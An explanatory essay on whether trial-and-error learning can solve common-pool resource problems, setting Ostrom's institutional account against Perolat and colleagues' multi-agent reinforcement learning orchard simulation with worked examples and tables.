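# Can trial-and-error learning solve common-pool resource problems without advanced cognition?

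## Shared resources, and what it means to solve the problem they pose

Many people can fish the same sea, graze animals on the same pasture or pump water from the same aquifer. Newcomers are hard to keep out, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Social scientists call such things common-pool resources, and have long asked why users ruin some of them and keep others going for generations. The usual explanation of the successes is that people talk, bargain, think about what others intend, and make and enforce rules. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) questioned whether all of that is necessary. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, simulated agents that could do none of these things and learned only from their own rewards. Some groups of these agents still arrived at sustainable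 use. The team ends the paper by asking how much of "human cognitive sophistication" the task requires. They note that nonhuman organisms also solve such problems, and suggest that trial-and-error learning alone "may sometimes be sufficient".

Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the problem is and on what counts as solving it.

### The resource and its users

Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, give common-pool resources two defining attributes. Excluding potential users is costly, and one person's use subtracts from what is available to others. A weather forecast has only the first attribute, because using it leaves no less for anyone else, so economists class it as a public good. Technology can change the cost of exclusion. Barbed wire, for example, made it practical to close rangeland that had been open to anyone with cattle. The term "common-pool"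 describes the resource, not who owns it or what rules apply. A resource is under open access when no rules limit who may enter or how much they may take. Much confusion in the older literature came from treating every shared pasture as open-access.

A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in a fishing ground, and a flow, which is the new growth it yields. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) writes that use can be sustained as long as users withdraw, on average, no more than the resource replenishes. The difficulty is that the flow depends on the stock, so fishers who take too many fish this year also reduce next year's growth.

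Taking units from the resource is appropriation. Building or maintaining the resource is provision, as when farmers dig an irrigation canal or clear silt from it. The boundary is not quite settled. Ostrom counts limits on withdrawal that protect the stock as provision, while Perolat and colleagues treat restraint in harvesting as part of appropriation and do not study provision. Whichever definition is used, their simulation tests whether agents learn to leave some apples on the tree, so it cannot show whether they would learn to build or maintain a resource.

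### One apple and twelve users

Suppose twelve users share an orchard in which fruit regrows only near other fruit. Taking an apple is worth 1 to the taker, but it reduces regrowth, leaving the group with 3 fewer apples later. Those 3 would have been shared equally, so each user loses 3/12, or 0.25. The net effect is 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for the taker and 1 − 3 = −2 for the group as a whole.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If an apple is worth 1 and taking it causes the group a loss of *C*, shared equally among *n* users, then a self-interested user takes it whenever *C*/*n* is less than 1. The group is worse off overall whenever *C* is more than 1. Private and common interest therefore conflict whenever *C* is between 1 and *n*. This range widens as the number of users grows, but it exists even with two.

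Now let every user face such a choice at once, each with an apple to take or leave.

| Other users who take | Payoff from refraining | Payoff from taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 11 | −2.75 | −2 |

Taking an apple leaves a user 0.75 better off in every row, so each user takes one and ends at −2, although all of them would have ended at 0 if they had all refrained. This is a small example of the tragedy of the commons. Everyone taking is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs. Everyone refraining is not an equilibrium, because any single user could move from 0 to +0.75 by taking an apple. Intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem, because a user who understands the situation and refrains on principle while the others keep taking goes from −2 to −2.75.

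A partial agreement can help. If five users refrain together, each gives up 1 but avoids 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 of lost regrowth, so each gains 0.25 even if the other seven keep picking. But each of the five could gain a further 0.75 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs some way to prevent this.

Exclusion, which means keeping others away from all or part of a resource, changes a user's incentives. A sole owner of the orchard who takes the apple gains 1 but loses 3 in regrowth, a net result of −2, so the owner has reason to leave it even without generosity or an agreement with anyone. Partial exclusion can also work. If two users share the orchard, each bears 1.5 of the loss and still does better to leave the apple. With three users, the taker breaks even, and with four or more, the taker gains.

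Even a sole owner will strip the tree if they value an apple next season at less than a third of an apple today. Ostrom makes a similar point about real fisheries, where villagers who hope their children will fish the same waters look further ahead than the operators of trawlers that can move along the coast.

### Ruin and waste

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Hardin (1968). A herder on an open pasture considers adding one more animal. The herder gets the proceeds, nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because everyone shares the damage. Every herder reasons this way, so they keep adding animals until the pasture fails. With these figures the herders as a group would roughly break even, so ruin follows only if the damage exceeds the value of the animal, as the 3 lost apples exceed the 1 picked. "Freedom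 in a commons brings ruin to all", Hardin concluded, and proposed private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as remedies. In 1985 Hardin narrowed the claim to an "unmanaged" commons under overpopulation, in a rewording reproduced in the textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*.

The argument predates 1968. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) trace it to lectures that William Lloyd gave in the 1830s, and report that the economists Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott usually get the credit for the first modern theory. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) was concerned with economic rent, the surplus of the value of the catch over the cost of catching it, rather than with ruin. He argued that most of what people called "depletion" or "overexploitation" in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yields no such rent.

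An example with invented numbers shows how the surplus disappears. Let *E* boats bring in a sustained yearly revenue of 10*E* − *E*², and let each boat cost 2 a year to run. Four boats earn 24 and cost 8, leaving the largest possible surplus, 16. Five boats catch the most fish, worth 25, but leave a surplus of 15. With open access, more boats join as long as the average boat earns more than it costs, because a newcomer has no reason to count the catch it takes from the others. Entry stops at eight boats, where revenue and cost are both 16 and no surplus remains. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy", Gordon wrote (quoted in Karpoff, 2021, *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*). There are still fish to catch at that point, since it would take ten boats to reduce the sustained catch to zero.

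Karpoff argues that Hardin mistook the cause of the problem, which he attributes to non-exclusive rights, whatever the population pressure. Whichever of them is right, destroying a resource is different from wasting what it could yield. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) call it a collapsing tragedy when selfish competition continues until the resource is gone, and a component tragedy when competition lowers the group's returns but the resource survives. Their examples include the Cape honey bee, whose workers can abandon the colony's work for their own reproduction until the colony collapses. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than would be best for the colony, but enough become workers for it to survive.

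A component tragedy is easy to miss because nothing visibly fails. Detecting one requires a benchmark, and Rankin and colleagues suggest using the success of a group whose members all share the same interests. The eight-boat fishery looks healthy until someone works out what four boats would have earned. Collapsing tragedies are also hard to observe, because they tend to destroy the population that biologists would have studied. A survey of living species will therefore make restraint look more common than it has been.

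### Four things "solved" can mean

A claim that some group has solved its common-pool problem may mean that the resource lasts, that the total yield is high, that users get fairly equal shares, or that they lose little to conflict. A group can achieve one of these without the others. The eight-boat fishery lasts but earns its owners nothing. The orchard with a single owner lasts and yields well, but eleven people have been shut out of it. Conflict can also use up the gains when the stock is safe. *The Nature of Common-Pool Resource Problems* (Gardner, Ostrom and Walker, 1990) points out that fighting over the best fishing spots raises the cost of a catch above what is needed to land the fish. Similarly, plants competing for sunlight put growth into tall stems that they would not need if their neighbours were short, even though the competition does not reduce the supply of light.

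Perolat and colleagues measure all four separately in their simulation, under the names sustainability, efficiency, equality and peace. Other authors combine some of them. Rankin and colleagues use "resolution" to mean that the conflict leaves the group no worse off, which is a demanding standard. Gardner and colleagues call a dilemma "resolved" if users once did worse than they feasibly could have and no longer do. Neither definition requires equal shares. So two researchers could agree on all the facts about a group and still disagree about whether it had succeeded.

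A shared resource may also survive without anyone having solved a problem. Gardner and colleagues stress that many shared resources pose no dilemma, because demand is too low for self-interested use to do harm. Even Hardin accepted that an open pasture might work tolerably well for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept down the numbers of people and cattle. A resource's survival is evidence of restraint only if its users were numerous and capable enough to ruin it.

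### What could produce restraint

Several processes might lead users to take less than they could. In rough order of what they require of the individual:

1. Natural selection is change across generations that occurs because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. The individual need not learn anything, or have a nervous system.
2. Trial-and-error learning happens within a lifetime. An individual repeats actions that were followed by reward and drops those that were not. It needs some lasting trace of what paid off, though no idea why.
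3. Copying requires an individual to observe what others do and, in its more useful forms, to tell which of them are doing well.
4. Planning requires a model of the resource. A user who knows that fruit regrows only near fruit can work out that stripping a tree is a mistake without ever having stripped one.
5. Negotiating rules draws on language, foresight and reasoning about other minds, and on the ability to make explicit rules and enforce them. These are the abilities that "advanced cognition" refers to in this debate.

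The list does not rank the processes by how well they work. In the orchard with twelve users, a taker always ends up 1 ahead of a refrainer in the same group, so anyone who copies the most successful neighbour will copy a taker. A trial-and-error learner that responds accurately to its own rewards will also learn to take, since taking yields 0.75 more whatever the others do. A planner reaches the same answer faster. None of these processes will lead to restraint unless something returns the benefit of restraint to the individual who shows it, or penalises taking. Exclusion can do this, and so can a rule backed by a fine of more than 0.75, provided that someone detects the breach and collects the fine. The case for trial-and-error learning therefore depends on whether learners can change the incentives in this way without first agreeing to do so.

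Restraint in bacteria shows that a process without thought can produce it, but that process is natural selection, and whether learning can do the same remains open. Selection and learning both keep what worked and discard what did not, and Gardner and colleagues group them when they distinguish strategies that come from "an evolutionary or learning process" from those that come from a deliberate change of rules. That grouping is harmless for many purposes, but here the difference affects what the evidence shows. Rankin and colleagues remark that organisms with little cognitive ability frequently resolve the tragedy, and Perolat and colleagues cite this review for their own observation about nonhuman organisms. The review's cases are largely ones of natural selection, in microbes, plants and social insects. Selection works on descendants, often over very many generations, and can favour restraint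 because it benefits relatives, whereas a fisher who learns by trial and error has one lifetime and one stream of rewards.

Real users also combine these processes. The view that people succeed by making rules comes mainly from Ostrom's work, but she assumes that they also do "a considerable amount of trial-and-error learning" along the way. Dams wash out in the first heavy rains, and some rules cannot be enforced because nobody can monitor them. Evidence that fishers learn from their mistakes therefore does not favour either view. Evidence about how users fare when they can learn but cannot talk or make rules would help to decide between them.

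The claim at issue is that trial-and-error learning is sometimes sufficient, meaning that under some conditions it produces effective use of a shared resource without help from advanced cognition. This is a modest claim, because one clear case would establish it and failures elsewhere would not refute it. The claim that learning is generally sufficient is much stronger, and would need success across resources that differ in how fast they regrow, how many users they have and how easily those users can keep each other out. A third claim is that people in fact manage their fisheries by trial and error. No simulation could establish this by itself, because most people may rely on advanced cognition even where learning alone would be enough.

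## The view that people succeed by bargaining and making rules

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) makes the best-developed case for bargaining and rules. She starts from the claim that users who act independently will usually earn less than they could have by coordinating, and at worst will destroy the resource. If she is right, users who only learn from their own rewards should do badly, or at best waste much of what the resource could yield.

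The book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*, uses a small game to show why users might do better to organise themselves than to wait for a government. Two herders share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. As with picking in the orchard, overgrazing pays better whatever the other does. A government could make restraint the better choice by fining overgrazers 2, provided its inspectors can tell who has overgrazed. But if they are right only 70% of the time, they also fine 30% of the herders who kept to the limit. When the other herder shows restraint, restraint then earns 9.4 on average and overgrazing 9.6. Both herders overgraze, and each averages −1.4 after fines, which is worse than the 0 they would earn without a government. The fine helps only if the inspectors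 are right more than 75% of the time.

Alternatively, the herders can negotiate a contract before the season starts and pay someone to enforce it. Neither will sign unless the terms are acceptable, so they split the meadow equally, and both gain as long as each one's share of the enforcement cost stays below 10. Unlike an official from the capital, they know the meadow and see each other's animals every day. Ostrom doesn't present this as a cure-all, since herders can misjudge how many animals the meadow can support. The game also leaves out most of the difficulty, which is getting someone to draft the contract and finding an enforcer.

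### Three puzzles for a group of equals

An entrepreneur who organises a firm keeps the profit, and a ruler who organises a state keeps much of the tax revenue, so each has a reason to do the work. A village of fishers has nobody in that position. Ostrom describes three resulting problems in her second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*.

One problem is who supplies the rules. A good rule benefits every fisher, including those who did not help devise it, so everyone has reason to leave the work to someone else. Ostrom takes this point from the political scientist Robert Bates, who adds that people who all want a rule may still fight over which one, because different rules favour different people. Bates looks to trust for a solution. When people are unsure how others will behave, they can benefit from signalling a willingness to cooperate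 in the hope that others will reciprocate. Ostrom does not list the mental abilities this process requires, but they are considerable. Somebody has to imagine a new arrangement, estimate how people would fare under it, and describe it to them. The listeners have to judge whether the proposer is sincere.

Users also need a reason to believe each other's promises to obey the rules. An irrigator who agreed in spring to take water only in turn may lose a whole crop by waiting during a summer drought. Ostrom's condition is that keeping the rule must be worth more than breaking it, after subtracting the expected sanction. If waiting is worth 2 and stealing water is worth 10, the penalty must exceed 8 if every theft is punished, or 16 if only half are. Users can also promise to keep the rule only as long as the others do, and people who have absorbed a norm of honesty feel shame when they break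 their word. Some conditional strategies take very little thought. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, requires remembering only one round. A conditional promise among a hundred irrigators is harder, because each must predict what many others will do when tempted.

The last puzzle is monitoring. Watching for cheats and punishing them burdens the person who does it but benefits everybody. Ostrom quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who concluded that the first free-rider problem therefore leads to a second, and the second to a third. The other puzzles depend on this one, because without monitoring nobody can make a believable promise, and without believable promises there is no point in proposing rules. Monitoring also takes some understanding, since an onlooker must know a rule to recognise a breach of it. Ostrom reserves the word "rule"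 for something that most of the people affected know about and expect others to enforce. Everyone knows such a rule and knows that the others know it, which involves fairly explicit reasoning about other minds.

### Alanya

Theory of this kind suggests that self-organisation should hardly ever happen, yet it does. Ostrom gives the example of the inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, drawing on a description by Fikret Berkes. About 100 fishers worked there, many of them in boats of two or three people. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, at times violently, and the competition raised their costs and left each boat unsure of its catch. Members of the local cooperative, to which half the fishers belonged, began experimenting with ways to allot the sites. After more than a decade of trial and error they had arrived at the following system:

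1. Each September the fishers draw up a list of everyone with a licence, including those outside the cooperative.
2. They also name and list the usable fishing sites, spacing them so that nets at one site do not block the fish from the next.
3. Everyone eligible draws lots for a starting site.
4. From September to January each fisher moves one site east every day. From January to May each moves west. The fish migrate through the area in one direction and later return, so the rotation gives everybody an equal chance at them.

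The SES Library, a collection of case studies at Arizona State University, adds that a master fisherman compiles the lists, though it is unclear how the fishers choose this person or how much authority the role carries. The fishers deposit the agreement with the mayor and the local gendarme but enforce it themselves, which the rotation makes easy. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so anyone who sneaks over from a poor site will run into the person with the strongest reason to object. The other fishers will back that person because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The few infractions that occurred were easily settled at the local coffeehouse.

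So nobody in Alanya had to be a selfless monitor. Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to model lotteries like Alanya's as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw assigns each player an action and nobody gains by deviating while the others comply. On this reading, the fishers needed a lot of thought and discussion to create the system, but perhaps not much to follow it.

Alanya is weaker evidence about restraint. The rotation settles who fishes where, but the rules Ostrom lists don't limit the total catch. She classes the underlying problem as one of assigning sites, which has a different structure from the herders' game. The fishers negotiated an end to conflict and unfairness, and stopped wasting effort racing for good spots. This doesn't show that they also saved a stock they would otherwise have fished out.

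Rules can also get people to build things. Ostrom describes a federation of nine Philippine irrigation societies, or *zanjeras*, whose members maintain a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam every rainy season, in some years three or four times. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous labour, and attendance was about 94%. Each farmer in a typical *zanjera* has one plot near the head of the canal and another near the tail, so all of them have both good and bad positions. The societies pay their officials with the use of land at the tail, which gives the officials a reason to make sure water reaches it. This arrangement looks designed by someone who had considered what officials would be tempted to do, although a long process of keeping whatever worked could also have produced it.

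### The design principles and how well they held up

The rules in Ostrom's long-lived cases have little in common. Established households hold the rights to the mountain commons in Japanese villages, individual male citizens hold them in Swiss villages, and in eastern Spain a farmer's right to water goes with a parcel of land. Ostrom therefore looked for general features behind the rules and proposed seven, plus an eighth for larger and more complex systems. She called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to say that any item was necessary. She chose these cases because they had lasted, so they could not show how often failed systems had the same features.

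Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) partly filled that gap in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They rated 91 later studies from 1 to 5 on how far each supported the principles. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". They also coded 77 cases for success or failure and for the presence of each principle, splitting three of the eight principles into two parts each. Many case descriptions lacked information on some of the principles, so the totals vary from row to row.

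| Condition | Present among successes | Present among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules on taking that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
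| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that depend on the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government does not challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Governance in nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

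Every condition is more common among the successes, and all but the last association are statistically significant at the 5% level. The row about users changing the rules is the closest to negotiation. It separates successes from failures fairly well, but six groups succeeded without it, so wide participation in rule-making seems helpful but not necessary. Almost every success had clear limits on who may use the resource, but people can exclude outsiders with or without negotiating, so this row is hard to count as evidence for either side of the debate.

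The causal direction is uncertain as well. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which villages with guards had forests in worse condition. The study's explanation was that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. The review's main limitation for judging how much cognition is needed, though, is that every community in it consisted of people who could talk, plan and make rules. It compares better institutions with worse ones and includes no group that could only learn by trial and error. Laboratory experiments come closer to testing such a group. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that isolated, anonymous participants overharvest and that simply letting them communicate reduces overharvesting.

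### Bargainers with different assumptions

The resource users Ostrom describes are mostly neighbours with similar stakes who expect to deal with each other for years. Other scholars who treat bargaining as central have assumed different kinds of users.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered what happens when people can bargain freely. In the earlier example of an orchard with twelve users, a picker gains 0.75 by taking an apple and the other eleven lose 0.25 each, or 2.75 in total. The eleven could each pay the picker 0.10 to leave the apple alone. The picker would then get 1.10 instead of 0.75, and each of the others would be 0.15 better off. The apple would stay on the tree regardless of who had the right to decide whether it was picked. If the eleven had that right, they would not need to pay the picker, whose gain of 0.75 would be too small to buy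 their permission.

This result requires free bargaining, clear rights and parties who know what the apple is worth. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly. The orchard deal creates a gain of 2 to share, so it fails if haggling and checking cost more than 2. Each of the eleven also has reason to let the other ten pay. Coase's bargainers have to be able to calculate and to rely on a contract, but they don't need shared norms or a common history.

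Gary Libecap studied negotiations over property rights in *Contracting for Property Rights* (1989). As *Contracting and the Commons* explains, Libecap treats the outcome of these negotiations as itself a collective-action problem. The bargainers differ, and each knows things the others don't. Suppose one boat lands 70 tonnes and another 30, and that limiting the catch now would eventually let them land 120 between them. Equal quotas of 60 would leave the first boat worse off, so its owner refuses. Quotas in proportion to past catches, 84 and 36, would benefit both, but they give each owner a reason to exaggerate past catches. Agreement may come late or never, even though everyone could gain from it. Being clever doesn't necessarily help, because parties who pursue their own shares more shrewdly may find it harder to settle.

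The political scientist Jack Knight went further in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), arguing that rules are largely by-products of struggles over who gets what. A boat owner with savings can hold out longer in a dispute than a fisher living on each day's catch, so the resulting rule favours the owner and may be neither fair nor efficient. Such a rule can form without a meeting, because people who repeatedly face stronger opponents come to expect that they will have to give way, and that expectation becomes the rule. Knight's account is the closest of the three to trial-and-error learning, since the weaker party could learn what to expect from experience alone.

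Ostrom accepts that powerful people who profit from the existing situation may block rule changes. But none of the long-lived cases from which she drew her principles involved users who differed greatly in wealth, skill, ethnicity or anything else that could strongly divide them. Her best evidence therefore comes from places where Knight's objection applies least.

### How much trial and error the view already contains

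Perolat and colleagues write that scholars usually conceive of self-organisation as "rational negotiation", and cite Ostrom as their example. "Negotiation" fairly describes the contract between the herders or the talks in the coffeehouse, but "rational" is more misleading. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom rejects as a general model the fully rational individual who knows every available strategy and its consequences. Perolat and colleagues also omit the trial-and-error learning in her 1990 account. She calls such learning "the only reasonable assumption" given how little users know about the resource and about each other, and accepts that the errors may include "perhaps even disasters".

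The trial and error in Ostrom's account does not support the view that learning is enough, because the resource users she describes are learning about rules as well as harvests. No fisher in Alanya could have tried out a rotation alone. Someone who moved one site east each morning while everyone else competed for the best spots would have learned only that moving east brings poor catches. The fishers had to adopt each version together, see how it went and revise it. Once the rotation was running, a fisher who simply returned to yesterday's good site would have come into conflict with whoever was entitled to it that day. An individual learner might well pick up the habit of moving east every day, but only after the others had started doing it.

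The resource users Ostrom describes also discuss what they learn, and in some settings they have to. In one of her examples, a farmer near the head of a canal takes less water. This may greatly help the farmers downstream, or it may help nobody, because the excess water would have reached them anyway. The farmer's own yield can look the same in both cases, so only someone who talks with the farmers downstream can tell whether taking less helped. Groundwater is harder still to understand, since mapping a basin may require a major investment in research by geologists and engineers. Ostrom studied a basin on the Californian coast that seawater was invading. Water companies, cities, oil companies and residents argued over who was to blame and what to do, and they did so in a private water association, in court and before the legislature. A single pump owner would have had trouble working out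 the cause from one well.

Individual learning may still work where the effects of overuse come back quickly to the person responsible, but these examples suggest that it will struggle where the damage is hidden, where it falls on somebody else, or where an improvement works only if everyone changes at once. Someone working by trial and error can also learn from a mistake only if enough of the resource survives for another attempt, whereas people who talk to each other can be warned by a neighbour's failure.

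The institutional case is weakest on how the rules began. Alanya's system is recent enough that its beginnings are on record, but for the older successes, Ostrom says she does not know what things were like before some users "in the mists of time" began to experiment with rules. In her Nobel lecture, she also allows that rules may evolve as people deal with one another, without anyone deliberately changing them. Lobster territories in Maine and irrigation in Bali are possible examples. A village assembly that upholds a rule today is good evidence that people maintain the rule by talking and enforcing, but much weaker evidence that an assembly invented it.

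## The view that trial and error can be enough

Ostrom's evidence can't show how people would fare with experience alone. Perolat and colleagues simulated users who learn only from experience. Researchers call these agents independent learners because each learns from its own rewards, without communicating with the others or modelling what they will do.

Standard game theory and Perolat and colleagues' model both simplify, but they leave out different things, and the researchers don't present theirs as more realistic. In the earlier orchard example, the payoffs were fixed and the only choice was whether to take an apple. In the simulation, agents also have to learn how to find apples and deal with rivals. They all learn at once, so each agent's incentives change as the others adapt. Perolat and colleagues suggest that groups can organise themselves through this gradual adjustment, even though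 no agent is trying to improve the group's results.

### The commons game

Twelve agents move around a grid on which apples grow. An agent picks an apple by stepping onto its square, which earns a reward of 1. At each step it can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It sees only 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It appears blue in its own view and every rival appears red, so it cannot tell rivals apart. It chooses each move from what it sees at that moment, with no memory of earlier moves, so it cannot play even a strategy as simple as tit for tat.

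The beam removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. No agent gains or loses points directly, but an agent that is hit misses whatever it would have picked in that time, and the one that fired loses the steps it spent chasing and aiming. The paper gives the beam's length as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another, which could matter because a longer beam makes it easier to keep rivals away. It also gives the length of an episode, after which the game resets, as both 1,000 and 1,100 steps. The calculations below use 1,000.

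An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of its site. If that chance is *p* per step and the number of nearby apples doesn't change, the apple takes an average of 1/*p* steps to grow back.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
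| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

This creates a dilemma. Suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each is within two squares of the other four. Three have apples and two are empty. Each empty site has a 5% chance of refilling at every step, so a new apple appears about every 10 steps, and an agent that takes only new apples can continue until the episode ends. If it also takes one of the original three, there are three empty sites with a 1% chance each, and the patch needs about 33 steps to get back to three apples. An agent that took only new apples would have picked about 3.3 in that time. A sole user who takes the extra apple therefore gets 1 instead of 3.3. But if twelve agents share the patch equally, an agent that holds back can expect only about 0.28 of those 3.3 apples, so it does better to take the 1. If any agent picks the last apple, nothing grows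 in the patch until the reset.

Perolat and colleagues ran their main experiment on a large open map, which they designed so that one agent could not exhaust the stock alone but several harvesting together easily could. The stock's survival is informative because twelve competent harvesters could have destroyed it.

### How the agents learn

The agents use a version of Q-learning. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe a learner that tries an action and judges it by the immediate reward plus its own estimate of how good the resulting situation is. For every combination of a situation *s* and an action *a*, it keeps a number, *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is its estimate of the total reward to come if it takes that action now and its best-rated actions afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each move it revises the number:

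*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s*′ is the new situation. The "max" picks out the action *b* that the learner currently rates highest there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a learner values stepping forward at 2. It steps onto an apple, earning a reward of 1, and arrives at a position where it values the best action at 3. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, its new estimate for stepping forward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 3), or about 2.2.

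Each estimate draws on the estimate for the next situation, so a step towards a full patch of apples gains value even though the step itself earns nothing. An agent can learn to leave an apple alone in the same way, if leaving it tends to lead to situations where the agent collects more. It doesn't need to know that apples grow near other apples. Watkins and Dayan call Q-learning a "primitive" form of learning, and it works without building a map of the world.

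The commons game has far too many possible views for an agent to store a number for each one, so a small neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the numbers instead. Every move is random at the start of training. The share of random moves then falls steadily to 10%, so the agents still experiment occasionally. With γ at 0.99, the agents are fairly short-sighted. An apple 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

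Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning eventually finds the true value of every action under certain conditions. The learner must keep a separate entry for each situation and action, and must try every action in every situation repeatedly. The probabilities of an action's results in a given situation must also stay fixed. The commons game breaks these conditions. The agents use a network instead of a table and see only part of the grid, and the results of an action change as the other eleven agents learn. No theorem therefore guarantees that they will learn to behave sensibly. Even a learner that met all the conditions would maximise only its own reward, which in a shared orchard can mean stripping the trees of fruit.

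### Measuring a group

An agent can become better at harvesting while everyone, itself included, collects less. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four measures of the whole group.

| Measure | What it records | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples the group collects per step | Higher means a larger total harvest |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all agents collect the same amount |
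| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples | About 500 if they collect evenly throughout |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if the beam never hits anyone |

The paper describes efficiency as an average over players, but its formula divides by the number of steps. Both versions rise and fall with the group's total.

Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ*R*ᵢ), where *N* is the number of agents and *R*ᵢ is what agent *i* collects in an episode. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, the formula counts their difference of 20 twice, which gives 40. Dividing that by 2 × 2 × 40, where the last 40 is the total number of apples, gives 0.25, so equality is 0.75. If one of twelve agents takes everything, equality is 1/12.

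The benchmark for sustainability follows from *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), which expresses the same idea as a fraction of the episode's length and gives 0.5 as the score for perfectly even collection. A group that harvests steadily but runs out of apples at step 500 scores about 250. The score depends on when agents collect apples, not on how many are left. Agents that waited and then picked every apple in the last 100 steps would score about 950, so a high score is weak evidence of sustainable harvesting unless the harvest is also large.

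Peace falls as agents lose time to being hit, whatever the reason for the shot. In an episode of 1,000 steps, twelve agents have 12,000 steps between them. If the beam hits agents 120 times, they lose 3,000 of those steps, and peace falls from 12 to 9.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes pick every apple. The agent learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing. So this kind of learner can show restraint when it alone benefits.

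Twelve agents on the open map went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

**Naïvety** lasted until about episode 900. At first, the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they walked over. They were so inefficient that apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was already close to its eventual peak. As they learned, they headed for denser patches. They also stopped using the beam, since firing brought them no benefit, and peace rose. Sustainability was already declining because better harvesters collected apples earlier in the episode.

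The **tragedy** phase followed once the agents had become good at harvesting. They picked apples so fast that the apples had no time to grow back, and in a video of this phase the orchard is bare about 500 steps into the episode. Although each agent had learned to do what raised its own reward, at the lowest point the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.

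**Maturity** began at about episode 1500. When only a few apples remain, an agent begins to benefit from firing the beam, because a rival that has been removed can't take them. Agents first did this when apples were very scarce, then learned to do it when apples were more and more abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. In a video of play after 3,900 episodes, the stock lasts the whole episode.

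Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active agents. An agent hit by the beam can't harvest for 25 steps, so frequent firing leaves fewer agents harvesting at any moment, and those that remain can pick freely with less risk of exhausting the stock. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, describe this as sustainability through "the exclusion of competing agents" instead of voluntary restraint. That seems right for the open map, where the beam reduced the number of pickers, so the agents didn't have to learn to leave apples on the tree.

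Firing was a waste of time while apples were plentiful. It became worthwhile only after the agents had made apples scarce, and this new incentive ended the collapse. The orchard example suggested that learners would need some way to change the incentives without first agreeing to do so. The agents in the commons game found one, but only after some 600 episodes of overharvesting. They could keep overharvesting for that long only because the orchard reset each time.

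A peer reviewer of Perolat and colleagues' paper asked how many runs the learning curves averaged, but the published caption gives no number. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues reproduced the collapse and recovery with DQN in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), but only in a single run. Their agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another popular method, never recovered.

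### The beam, the territory and the walls

To test whether the beam was responsible, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment on the open map with the beam disabled. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. The learning method and the kind of orchard were the same, but an agent could now respond to overharvesting only by harvesting less itself. This fits the orchard arithmetic. It also means that the main evidence for trial and error comes from learners that could effectively remove each other.

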